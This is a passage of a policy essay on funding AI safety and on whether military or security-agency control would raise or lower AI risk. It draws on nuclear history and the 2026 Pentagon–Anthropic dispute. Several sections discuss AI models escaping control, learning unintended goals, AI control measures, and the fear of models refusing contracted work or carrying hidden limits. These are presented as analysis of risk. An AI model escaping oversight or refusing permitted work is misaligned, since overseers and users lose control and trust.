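Many people also enjoy giving, or like others to see them give, and a government grant does not take that away. Ordinary donors are not much like the donor in the theory, who cares only about total funding, but effective altruists try to be, since they look for problems that other people neglect. So AI safety could see more crowding out than these studies suggest, and some of it would be deliberate. For example, a foundation could sensibly leave model testing to a well-funded government institute and pay for something else. In Britain, however, donors and companies have so far added money to the government institute's Alignment Project.

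### A case that ignores distant generations

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think a democratic government can't use the longtermist argument about future people. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, they point out that this argument would justify heavy taxes and cuts to pensions and medical care in exchange for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would throw out any government that tried this. They argue instead from the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use to evaluate road safety rules.

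They look at global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people, so their figures cover more than extinction. For the next 100 years they take Toby Ord's estimates of 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17 percent.

Spread evenly, the risk of a catastrophe is about 1.85 percent per decade. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, an American alive today has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

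Next they estimate the cost of a programme to reduce the danger, which includes vaccines, protective equipment, a network to detect new pathogens in waste water, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. The total is about $320 billion over ten years, and they use $400 billion to be safe. They assume the programme would lower the chance of a global catastrophe during that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

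American agencies put a value on such reductions by looking at what people pay to avoid small risks, or how much extra they earn for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they are together paying $7 million to save one life on average. The Department of Transportation's range for 2021 ran from about $7 million to $16.5 million, with a main figure of $11.8 million. Shulman and Thornley start with the lowest:

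- The programme saves about 181,500 American lives on average (0.1 percent × 5/9 × 330 million people, slightly rounded down).
- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7 percent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

So the programme passes the cost-benefit test, with benefits of $646 billion against a cost of $400 billion. About $517 billion of the benefits go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk is more realistic. The benefits would then be over 20 times the cost, using their main figure for the value of a life and a 3 percent discount rate.

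The obvious objection is that nobody knows these probabilities. Ord helped found effective altruism, and other people's estimates are not much firmer. Shulman and Thornley call the AI figures the most speculative of the three and admit that machine learning researchers once gave very different answers to slightly different wordings of a survey.

The 17 percent matters less than it seems to, because the benefit depends on how much the programme lowers the risk. The programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. If the risk is 1.85 percent per decade, that means removing about 3 percent of it. If the true risk is ten times smaller, the programme would have to remove about a third of it, which is much harder to believe. On these assumptions, no programme at this price could break even if the risk is below 0.06 percent.

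The AI spending is easier to defend because it is so cheap. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance. By their lowest valuation, that sum is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Most of the security officials in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey put the chance of extinction from AI within 50 years below 1 percent. If they mean half a percent, or about 0.1 percent per decade, the $10 billion would be worth spending even if it removed only 2 percent of the risk. An official who thinks extinction very unlikely could therefore still support the spending.

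It is harder to show that the money would reduce the risk at all. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of a 0.1-percentage-point reduction by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds like this one and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. That is plausible, but they appeal to intuition and offer no data.

Their $10 billion is also only $1 billion a year, and by Manifund's estimates donors alone may give more than that in 2026. On this budget, donations can already pay for the research, but the budget leaves out most of what supporters of state control want, such as guarded data centres and inspectors who can enter a lab. If the research really is that cost-effective, $10 billion is probably too little to spend on it.

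Shulman and Thornley also see a role for people who care about the far future. A safer world is good for nearly everyone, but hardly anyone gains enough personally to spend years campaigning for it. Their donations can fund campaigns that get the subject onto the political agenda, and taxpayers can then pay for the programme.

### Eight thousand to one

In an open letter to policymakers, *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, Knight Lee argues more simply that anyone who spends 8,000 times less on AI safety than on the military must believe the danger from AI is 8,000 times smaller. The United States spends about $800 billion a year on its military, and Lee puts spending on AI safety at about $0.1 billion.

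If military threats are equivalent to less than an 8 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, the AI risk would have to be below 0.001 percent to justify present budgets. In the surveys Lee cites, the typical AI expert put the risk at between 5 and 12 percent, and the typical superforecaster (someone with an excellent prediction record) put it at 2.1 percent. Lee says a politician must be almost certain that both groups are wrong to keep the present budgets.

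One commenter called the letter's opening claim a non sequitur, because budgets don't have to match the size of the dangers. Another pointed out that spending should depend on how much good an extra dollar does. Lee addresses this in a footnote by assuming that spending 10 percent more would reduce both dangers by a similar proportion.

Some algebra shows how much depends on the footnote. Let H be the expected harm from a danger, in dollars, and suppose that spending 1 percent more reduces H by e percent. A government should keep raising its spending S until the extra 1 percent costs as much as it saves, which happens when

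S = e × H.

Lee's rule is right if e is the same for both dangers. With Lee's 8 percent for military threats and the superforecasters' 2.1 percent for AI, H is about four times larger for military threats than for AI. A ratio of 8,000 would be justified only if an extra 1 percent worked about 2,100 times better against military threats than against AI.

That is hard to believe, and Lee has a good reply to the objection that nobody knows what works. If there is a 50 percent chance that extra AI spending is as useful as extra military spending, then on average it is at least half as useful. That uncertainty would justify dividing the budget by two, not by 2,100. Lee also imagines a country whose generals don't know how to stop enemy drone swarms from destroying its tanks. Such a country would be unlikely to cut its defence budget in response.

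The commenters still made two good points. The first was that extra money might speed up AI, in which case e would be negative and the right budget could be zero. The dispute over Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is about this possibility. The second, in one commenter's words, was that "Concrete plans translate into a budget." The formula compares small increases, such as 10 percent more for a $100 million field, and a few good research groups could use that extra $10 million. Nobody could spend $800 billion on AI safety next year without wasting nearly all of it. The military budget is also an odd standard, since it pays for much besides preventing catastrophes and may itself be too large.

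Lee's ratio is also out of date. Manifund's total for donors in 2026 would lower it to about 540, but the letter was addressed to governments.

### How grants helped to secure Soviet weapons

Private donors have tried to reduce other dangers to whole countries, but the Pentagon ended up paying for their best-known success, the Nunn-Lugar programme. The programme, named after US Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, helped secure and destroy many of the roughly 27,000 nuclear weapons the Soviet Union had when it was falling apart in 1991.

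Foundations had funded work on nuclear dangers for years before the Soviet Union collapsed. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, began a programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983, according to its *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012). In 1989 the MacArthur Foundation gave the Brookings Institution, a think tank, $5 million over five years. Grants from the two foundations supported a group of scholars that included Ashton Carter at Harvard and William Perry at Stanford. In 1991 Carter's team finished a study of how the Soviet system for controlling nuclear weapons might break down.

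*Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013), by the historian Benjamin Soskis, reconstructs what happened next. That autumn Nunn and Representative Les Aspin proposed using defence funds to help the Soviet Union. They had to withdraw the plan because Congress saw it as foreign aid and the White House gave it little support. Six days later, on 19 November, Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter, Perry and a colleague to a meeting with Nunn and Lugar. Carter presented his study, then stayed behind with the senators' staff to draft a bill. Two days after that he repeated the briefing to 16 senators over breakfast. Before the end of the month the Senate had voted 86 to 8 for the new plan, with support from several senators who had opposed the first. Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen opinion in the Senate change so fast.

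The senators at the breakfast backed a $500 million proposal, a hundred times MacArthur's grant. By 2009 the programme had helped dismantle or eliminate 7,514 warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles and 32 nuclear submarines. Perry and Carter later took senior jobs at the Pentagon, where Carter was responsible for the programme.

The Commonwealth Club gives the foundations too much credit when it says that the scholars conceived the Nunn-Lugar approach. Nunn had worried about the weapons for some time, and his staff were already working on a similar plan when Carter arrived. Soviet officials and researchers had also come to Washington to ask for help. Soskis thinks Congress might well have passed something similar without the grants, though almost certainly later. A delay of a few months could have been very dangerous while a nuclear power was collapsing.

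The foundations kept funding smaller projects after the government was paying. When the Department of Energy began helping Russia's closed nuclear cities find civilian work for their scientists, Carnegie Corporation of New York (2010) supported a private council that advised on the effort, starting with a $25,000 planning grant.

Donors who work on AI policy have copied much of this, including paying for experts who later join the government. Their case is harder to make, because the Soviet weapons plainly existed and Nunn was already looking for a plan, while few senators today are looking for one to prevent extinction by AI.

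### The uranium at Vinca

After leaving the Senate, Nunn founded a charity, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), with the media owner Ted Turner. In 2002 NTI helped pay to secure highly enriched uranium, a job most people would expect governments to handle alone. A poorly guarded research reactor at Vinca, near Belgrade, held enough of the uranium for about two and a half bombs, and the United States, Russia and Yugoslavia agreed that terrorists might steal it. But Yugoslavia also wanted help with 2.4 tons of radioactive spent fuel and with closing the reactor, according to *NTI Commits $5 Million To Help Secure Vulnerable Nuclear Weapons Material* (2002).

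NTI, a charity, promised up to $5 million to deal with the radioactive hazards at the site. UPI (2002) reported that the American government spent nearly $3 million, mostly on packing, transport and security, and that the State Department called NTI's gift "key to the project's success". The charity pledged more than the government spent, probably because it could pay for the part of the deal that Yugoslavia cared about most.

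Donations could not have moved the uranium without governments. Bleek (2003) describes how technicians loaded the fuel onto a truck and then waited for about twelve hours under heavy security, with orders not to contact their families. The convoy left early on 22 August, at a time that even the participating American scientists did not know.

Removing the spent fuel took longer and cost more. In 2008, six years after the gift, the project still needed $25 million, according to Scoop's *UN-backed effort to remove dangerous nuclear fuel from Serbia moves ahead*. According to NS Energy, Serbia eventually gave $11 million, the United States $7 million and Russia $3 million, and most of the rest of the $25 million came from the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Czech Republic. The European Community added $11.1 million for repackaging damaged fuel and other preparations. Overall, NTI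 gave $5 million of about $41 million, or 12 percent. Its gift was enough to secure the deal for the uranium but not to finish the clean-up, and the governments took years to find the rest.

### When donors leave or run short

A foundation can stop giving whenever it likes. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private funders of nuclear policy work, announced that it would leave the field. The nuclear danger remained, and within a year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Governments kept guarding and dismantling weapons because they had their own budgets for it. Think tanks and university groups lost funding, including the kind of researchers who had produced Carter's study.

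Other donors have tried to preserve that expertise. In April 2025 a group led by Carnegie promised $10.2 million for work on nuclear risks, including their connections with space and AI, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). Losing Coefficient Giving would hurt AI safety more, since it supplies a larger share of the field's money and many of its grantees have no government funding to fall back on.

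Asteroid detection is a clear case of donations falling short. A large asteroid could cause a global catastrophe, and astronomers know how to look for them. In 2012 the B612 Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by former astronauts, announced that it would build a space telescope called Sentinel with private money. It needed about $450 million and never came close to raising it. NASA ended its cooperation agreement with B612 in 2015, and the foundation later gave up on the telescope and turned to a project it could afford, software that finds asteroids in images other telescopes have already taken.

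In 2022 NASA committed itself to a telescope with the same purpose, NEO Surveyor, at a cost of about $1.2 billion. B612 can't take credit for starting it, because scientists were already proposing a similar mission to NASA before B612 announced Sentinel. The state did not do very well either. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, and NASA missed the deadline by a long way, even though the danger was uncontroversial and the telescope was cheap by federal budget standards.

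AI donors have much more money than B612 ever did. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed over three-quarters of the price of the Sentinel telescope, and at its current pace it could pay for two such telescopes a year. AI donors would lack the money only for much larger projects, such as training and running the most advanced models for safety research.

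## Whether military control would lower or raise the danger

The American defence budget could cover projects of that size many times over. But the money would help only if the agency spending it reduced the danger, and people who study military technology disagree about whether it would. Security agencies might keep dangerous models away from spies and terrorists, but they might also turn AI into a weapon sooner than companies would, and take bigger risks to do it.

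### Enemies and accidents

Armed forces and intelligence agencies mostly deal with adversaries, who mean harm and change their methods when blocked. Some routes to an AI catastrophe involve an adversary, but others start by accident, when a developer builds a system that behaves in ways nobody intended.

| What goes wrong | What would help most | Who has the most practice |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign spy steals a model's weights | Guarded buildings, staff vetting, counter-intelligence | Security agencies |
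| A rival sabotages a data centre or corrupts training data | Physical protection, checks on suppliers and staff | Security agencies |
| A terrorist uses a model to design a pathogen | Safeguards in the model, screening of DNA orders, intelligence about the group | AI companies, health agencies and security agencies |
| A model learns goals its makers did not intend | Better training methods and tests | AI researchers |
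| A model escapes from its developer's computers | Finding the copies and cutting off their computing power | Cybersecurity staff in companies and government |

Guards cannot correct a model that has learned the wrong goals, and a secret project would have fewer outside researchers to notice the mistake. Intelligence agencies do have one relevant skill: they know how to handle employees who may secretly work for someone else. They limit what each person can see, require two people for dangerous actions and watch for odd behaviour. Researchers on AI control, such as those at Redwood Research, treat models in much the same way. But an agency investigating a person can question his friends and check his bank account, and it has never faced a spy far cleverer than all of its investigators, as a future model might be.

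Stealing a model can also cause an accident, because the thief may understand it less well than its makers do and lose control of it. So even someone who worries only about accidents has a good reason to want security agencies to guard the labs.

### Rehearsing a loss of control

An AI that had escaped and was resisting attempts to stop it would look much more like an enemy, and military experience of hunting intruders in computer networks would become useful. Gruetzemacher (2026) writes that a lot of research covers how to prevent a loss of control, but very little covers what to do afterwards. He divides the work into response, which means containing the AI and neutralising the threat, and resilience, which means preparing infrastructure and institutions to limit the damage.

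*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. The players acted as the principals committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and had to recommend how the government should respond. The exercise belongs to a series in which RAND presents the committee with an acute crisis for American national or economic security.

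A real committee would first have to work out whether the AI was acting for itself or for a foreign government. Blaming China for an accident might start a war, while mistaking a Chinese attack for an accident might lead the committee to share its defences with the attacker. If an AI had escaped, China could be a necessary partner, since copies might be running in Chinese data centres. Intelligence agencies are the part of government best placed to work out who is responsible, though their training may incline them to suspect a foreign government.

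Earlier planners had also considered accidents and enemies together. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) planned for three emergencies: an AI that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a model's weights, and users who bypass a public model's safeguards to make biological weapons. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) still found gaps in the American government's preparations and uncertainty about who had authority to act. Security officials surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology made similar complaints.

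*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), also from RAND, recommends that governments and developers build strong safety cultures and make systems secure by design. Much of that work happens inside a company long before any emergency.

China has given some of its planning for AI emergencies to a civilian standards committee, TC260. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), the committee drafted a guide to emergencies involving generative AI services in December 2024 and issued an updated version in September 2025. So a country can prepare for an AI emergency without putting its army in charge of AI. Security agencies would be useful for guarding models and tracking down any that escaped, but they have no obvious advantage in building models that would not try to escape.

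### When a warning starts a weapons programme

People who want security agencies to lead usually hope that officials will be careful once they understand how powerful AI could become. Critics expect the opposite, because a government that believes superintelligence could win any war has a strong reason to build it, and an even stronger one to build it before its rivals do.

The physicist Leo Szilard is the standard example. He saw early that an atomic bomb was possible, tried to persuade other physicists to keep their fission research secret, and drafted Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt. A study by Katja Grace, which Hatz summarises, found that Szilard's efforts to prevent a catastrophe had limited or ambiguous success at best. Szilard feared a German bomb, but Germany never came close to building one. The United States built one instead, and by July 1945 Szilard was petitioning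 President Truman for restraint in using it.

Szilard's warning was still reasonable, because he could not have known how badly the German project would go. Alarm can also lead private groups, not just governments, to build the technology that worries them. OpenAI's founders started the company partly because they feared what Google might do with advanced AI.

When Open Philanthropy funded CSET, it shared Richard Danzig's worry about the pursuit of technological superiority. Danzig argued in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that when many armed forces rush to adopt complex new technologies, each adds to the risk of accidents, unexpected interactions between systems, misunderstandings and sabotage. A pathogen or an AI system that one country releases by mistake can harm all the others. Danzig did not think that keeping a human in charge of each decision would solve this, because the human often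 depends on information from the machine.

Some invented numbers show why superiority is a poor defence. Suppose that five armed forces each run a 2 percent chance per year of a serious AI accident, independently of one another. The chance of at least one accident in a year is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10 percent.

Even if the strongest of the five made its own systems perfectly safe, it could still face an 8 percent chance of an accident elsewhere. If its success also frightened the other four into moving faster, it might be in more danger than before.

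Danzig wanted the United States military to plan for accidents and discuss them with allies and opponents, but he was not asking the country to disarm. A security agency could do both. In its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment, which suggests that it was not following his advice.

### Could a lead pay for caution?

Supporters of a national project reply that a race is dangerous only when it is close. A country with a secure one-year lead can stop and spend part of it making its systems safe, as Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed.

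Suppose that launching a superintelligent system immediately carries a 40 percent chance of losing control of it, and that every six months of safety work halves the chance. After t months of work, the chance is

40 percent × 0.5^(t/6).

In this example, which also uses invented numbers, a government with a 12-month lead could reduce the risk to 10 percent before its rival caught up, while one with a two-month lead could reduce it only to 32 percent. In the formal models of technology races that Hatz reviews, races between closely matched competitors are also particularly dangerous. In one of these models, by Stafford and colleagues, better safety methods can increase the danger if they encourage a developer to launch a less mature system sooner.

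The country would need to have such a lead and keep it. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy. He concludes that even a lab guarded as closely as Los Alamos would have only a small lead over its rivals, leaving hardly any time for safety research.

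A secure lead may also hinder a treaty, as it did with the Baruch Plan in 1946. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. A lead might therefore allow more time for safety research but make it harder to agree on a halt.

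A government with a lead in AI might not use it to proceed cautiously. The United States had a large lead in nuclear weapons in 1949, and its leaders had to decide what to do with it.

### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, when the United States already had well over a hundred. Some American officials and scientists immediately called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", though nobody yet knew how to make one work. It could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

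The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, and in October 1949 they unanimously recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Most of them thought that the United States should never build it and that it might become an instrument of genocide. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate opinion proposing that the United States invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the bomb. Their plan required little trust, because American instruments could probably detect a Soviet test and the existing atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. Three of the five commissioners also opposed the programme.

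The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. On 31 January 1950 Truman met for about seven minutes with the three officials he had asked for advice. He asked whether the Russians could build it. They said yes, and he decided to go ahead.

Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb counts against the argument that a lead allows caution. He was far ahead and had a cautious option, but the mere possibility that the Soviet Union would catch up was enough to persuade him to proceed. The decision also counts against blaming soldiers alone. The Joint Chiefs pressed for the bomb, but Truman was a civilian, as were several of its keenest supporters, including the physicist Edward Teller.

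Truman may have been right about the Soviet Union. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Soviet scientists had begun work on such a bomb before Truman's decision. Still, nobody tried the Fermi and Rabi plan, and the United States would have lost only part of its lead by waiting for evidence of a Soviet test.

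The first American hydrogen device exploded in November 1952. In March 1954 a test called Castle Bravo released about 15 megatons, roughly two and a half times what its designers had predicted. The designers, who included some of the best physicists in the world, had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. This was the sort of accident Danzig had in mind.

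### Why great powers rarely treat a danger as shared

The political scientist Nathan Sears studied cases like this in his 2023 thesis *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*. "Macrosecuritization" means treating something as a threat to humanity's survival and taking exceptional measures together. Sears asked why great powers so often fail to do this even when their leaders admit everyone is in danger.

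A leader can see nuclear weapons as a threat to humanity, which calls for sharing control of the technology, or as a threat from Moscow, which calls for having more of them than Moscow does. Sears argued that the national view tends to prevail when great powers distrust one another. After 1945, American and Soviet officials both spoke of the danger to civilisation, but each government's plan for controlling atomic energy would have left its own side safer than the other.

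Applied to AI, this would turn the concern that "superintelligence might kill everyone" into the concern that "Chinese superintelligence might kill us". A defence ministry seems especially likely to make this shift, because legislatures fund it to address foreign threats. The Trump administration's measures in 2026 are consistent with this, since they dealt mainly with hackers, rivals and the needs of the armed forces.

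Sears had only a few cases to work with, and rivals do sometimes cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War. That was easier than sharing control of the atom because neither country gained power over the other by doing it. AI safety research could fall between these two cases. In another study that Hatz reviews, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Simple methods were easier to share than complex ones, which required engineers from both sides to work together and risk revealing secrets about their countries' weapons. A method for controlling superintelligence would probably be complex, and explaining it might reveal a lot about how to build the AI.

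### Security as an argument against rules

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, thinks that talk of an AI race already makes governments less willing to regulate. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation by American states, but the moratorium did not become law. Supporters said the country would otherwise lose the race to China, and OpenAI and Google used similar language when they advised the White House on its AI plan.

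Abiri rejects all three assumptions needed to justify a country giving up its AI rules: that it would gain a lasting lead, that rules slow companies down, and that going faster would make the country safer. He argues that rivals catch up within months, and that clear rules can help companies by telling them what they may be liable for. Fewer rules would also give hackers and makers of biological weapons better tools, and encourage companies to deploy AI that nobody can control. If every country reasons the same way, all of them end up with weaker rules and none gets a secure lead.

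Abiri's point about lasting leads is convincing, though it also implies that regulation is harder, because a model that American rules keep off the market may soon have a Chinese equivalent. His claim that good rules cost little is weaker. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental standards, which did not require a car company to stop building more powerful cars. A licensing system that could halt a training run would certainly slow some AI developers. People who fear extinction would mostly be pleased about that, so they may not need to argue that good rules cost little.

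The events of 2026 only partly fit his account. The Commerce Department cited security when it made Anthropic withdraw two models, and an order about security led to the NSA's tests of hacking skill. An administration that disliked regulation accepted those restrictions because they concerned security. Treating AI as a military matter can therefore lead to rules as well as block them, but the rules it has led to so far are about what an enemy or criminal might do with a model, and few of them would stop a government from building an uncontrollable model of its own.

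### Bombs that never went off by accident

Armed forces have handled nuclear weapons since 1945, and there has been no known accidental nuclear explosion. At the height of the Cold War there were tens of thousands of these weapons, and some were aboard aircraft that crashed and submarines that sank. Anyone who argues that soldiers are too reckless to manage a dangerous technology has to explain this record.

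Militaries have avoided nuclear disaster partly through luck. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One completed most of its arming steps, and a government engineer who later studied the accident concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented an explosion. In November 1979 computers at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported it as a false alarm.

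About 80 years without an accidental detonation is good evidence against a very high risk but weaker evidence against a moderate one. If the chance had been 1 percent every year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would still have been

0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 45 percent.

If the risk had been 4 percent a year, the chance of seeing this record would have been about 4 percent, so a risk that high is hard to reconcile with the record. For a danger that could kill everyone, the annual risk would need to be much lower than the record can demonstrate.

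Safety measures, as well as luck, contributed to the record. Engineers designed warheads so that a fire or crash would be very unlikely to set off a nuclear explosion. The military required two people to be present whenever anyone handled a weapon, and it later fitted electronic locks that open only with a code. The US Navy had a similar success with submarines. After USS Thresher sank in 1963, killing all 129 people aboard, the Navy began strict checks on materials, welding and design. It has not lost a submarine that passed those checks.

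In *Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser describes two conflicting requirements for a nuclear weapon. It must always explode when the president orders it to and never explode otherwise. Civilian weapon designers tended to worry about accidental or unauthorized explosions, while commanders worried that the weapons would fail in a war. Some commanders resisted locks and other safety devices for years for that reason. The safety record therefore depended partly on civilian engineers and officials who pushed the armed forces to accept precautions.

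The political scientist Scott Sagan was more pessimistic. He studied near-accidents for *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found that secrecy and loyalty often stopped military units from admitting mistakes and learning from them. He also found that backup systems sometimes caused new failures.

AI would be harder to make safe with these methods. A warhead stays the same for years, engineers know how it works, and a second officer can see whether the first is turning the key. Nobody fully understands what happens inside a large AI model, and new models appear every few months. In 2003 the US military's Patriot missile batteries, which used much simpler automation, mistook a British jet and an American one for enemy weapons and shot them down, killing three airmen. The Pentagon has an independent office that tests weapons in realistic conditions, but in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth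 ordered it to cut its staff by about half.

### The leak at Sverdlovsk

The worst known accident in a military biological weapons programme happened in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Kanatjan Alibekov, who later helped run the Soviet programme and then moved to the United States, said that workers had removed a clogged air filter and the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it.

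Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Two years later the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day. The secrecy made the accident worse because doctors did not know what their first patients had inhaled.

A Western military might not behave like the Soviet one, which was running the laboratory in violation of a treaty. Civilian laboratories have had leaks too. But the people running a secret project have an extra reason to hide an accident, because admitting it would reveal the project. If a classified AI system copied itself to outside computers, the first days might matter most, and the owners of those computers might be the last to find out.

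### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives some evidence of how a modern military would treat an AI company's safety warnings. Arguments about this were mostly guesswork until 2026. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, has the most detailed public account of how the dispute began.

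American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans.

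Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. The reliability claim came from people who had trained and tested the model. The surveillance argument was more political, since Anthropic wanted a stricter limit than Congress had set.

The Pentagon's main reason was that the law and elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide what the armed forces may do. It also worried that a commander facing incoming missiles could not wait for a supplier's permission. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Michael also feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour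 during a war. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defended the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), stressing the uncertainty that arises when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, a category Congress had created with foreign sabotage in mind, or use emergency powers to compel it. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it.

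Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, which he accused of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day.

Anthropic challenged the supply-chain label in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not followed the law on supply-chain risks. Anthropic could not see, change or switch off a model that the Pentagon was already running, and the government had backed away from its claim that the company had a "backdoor". A day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that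 they were "very close" to a deal.

A month later a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law. The majority thought the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the contract allowed (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At a hearing in May she had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach" (Whitford 2026).

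After the two rulings, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors remain blocked by Lin, but the Pentagon can still remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its lawyers say the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), published on 20 November, predicts that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

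Katsas's fear is better founded than Lin's ruling might suggest. Anthropic cannot access a model after delivery, but it trains the next one, and the Pentagon's tests might miss a hidden limit. This risk applies to every supplier, however. During the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model, so if black boxes are too unpredictable for war, replacing Claude with another one does not help.

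The dispute resembles the old conflict over nuclear weapons. The Pentagon worried that Claude might not work when a commander needed it, while Anthropic worried that it might kill someone when it should not. A military needs people to press both concerns. Hegseth had good reason to refuse a supplier's veto, but he could have just cancelled the contract, as Dean Ball suggested, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. He also tried to cut Anthropic off from other customers, which gave the remaining suppliers a reason to keep quiet about their own models' weaknesses.

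For extinction risk, the worrying part of the episode is how a security agency responded when a developer said its own system was not ready. The episode does not show that the Pentagon would have lost control of Claude. Both sides expected people to stay in command, and nothing in Lin's account shows that officials planned to put Claude in an autonomous weapon without testing it.

### What is known about Minab

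The day after Hegseth's announcement, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. That day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The military had used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system.

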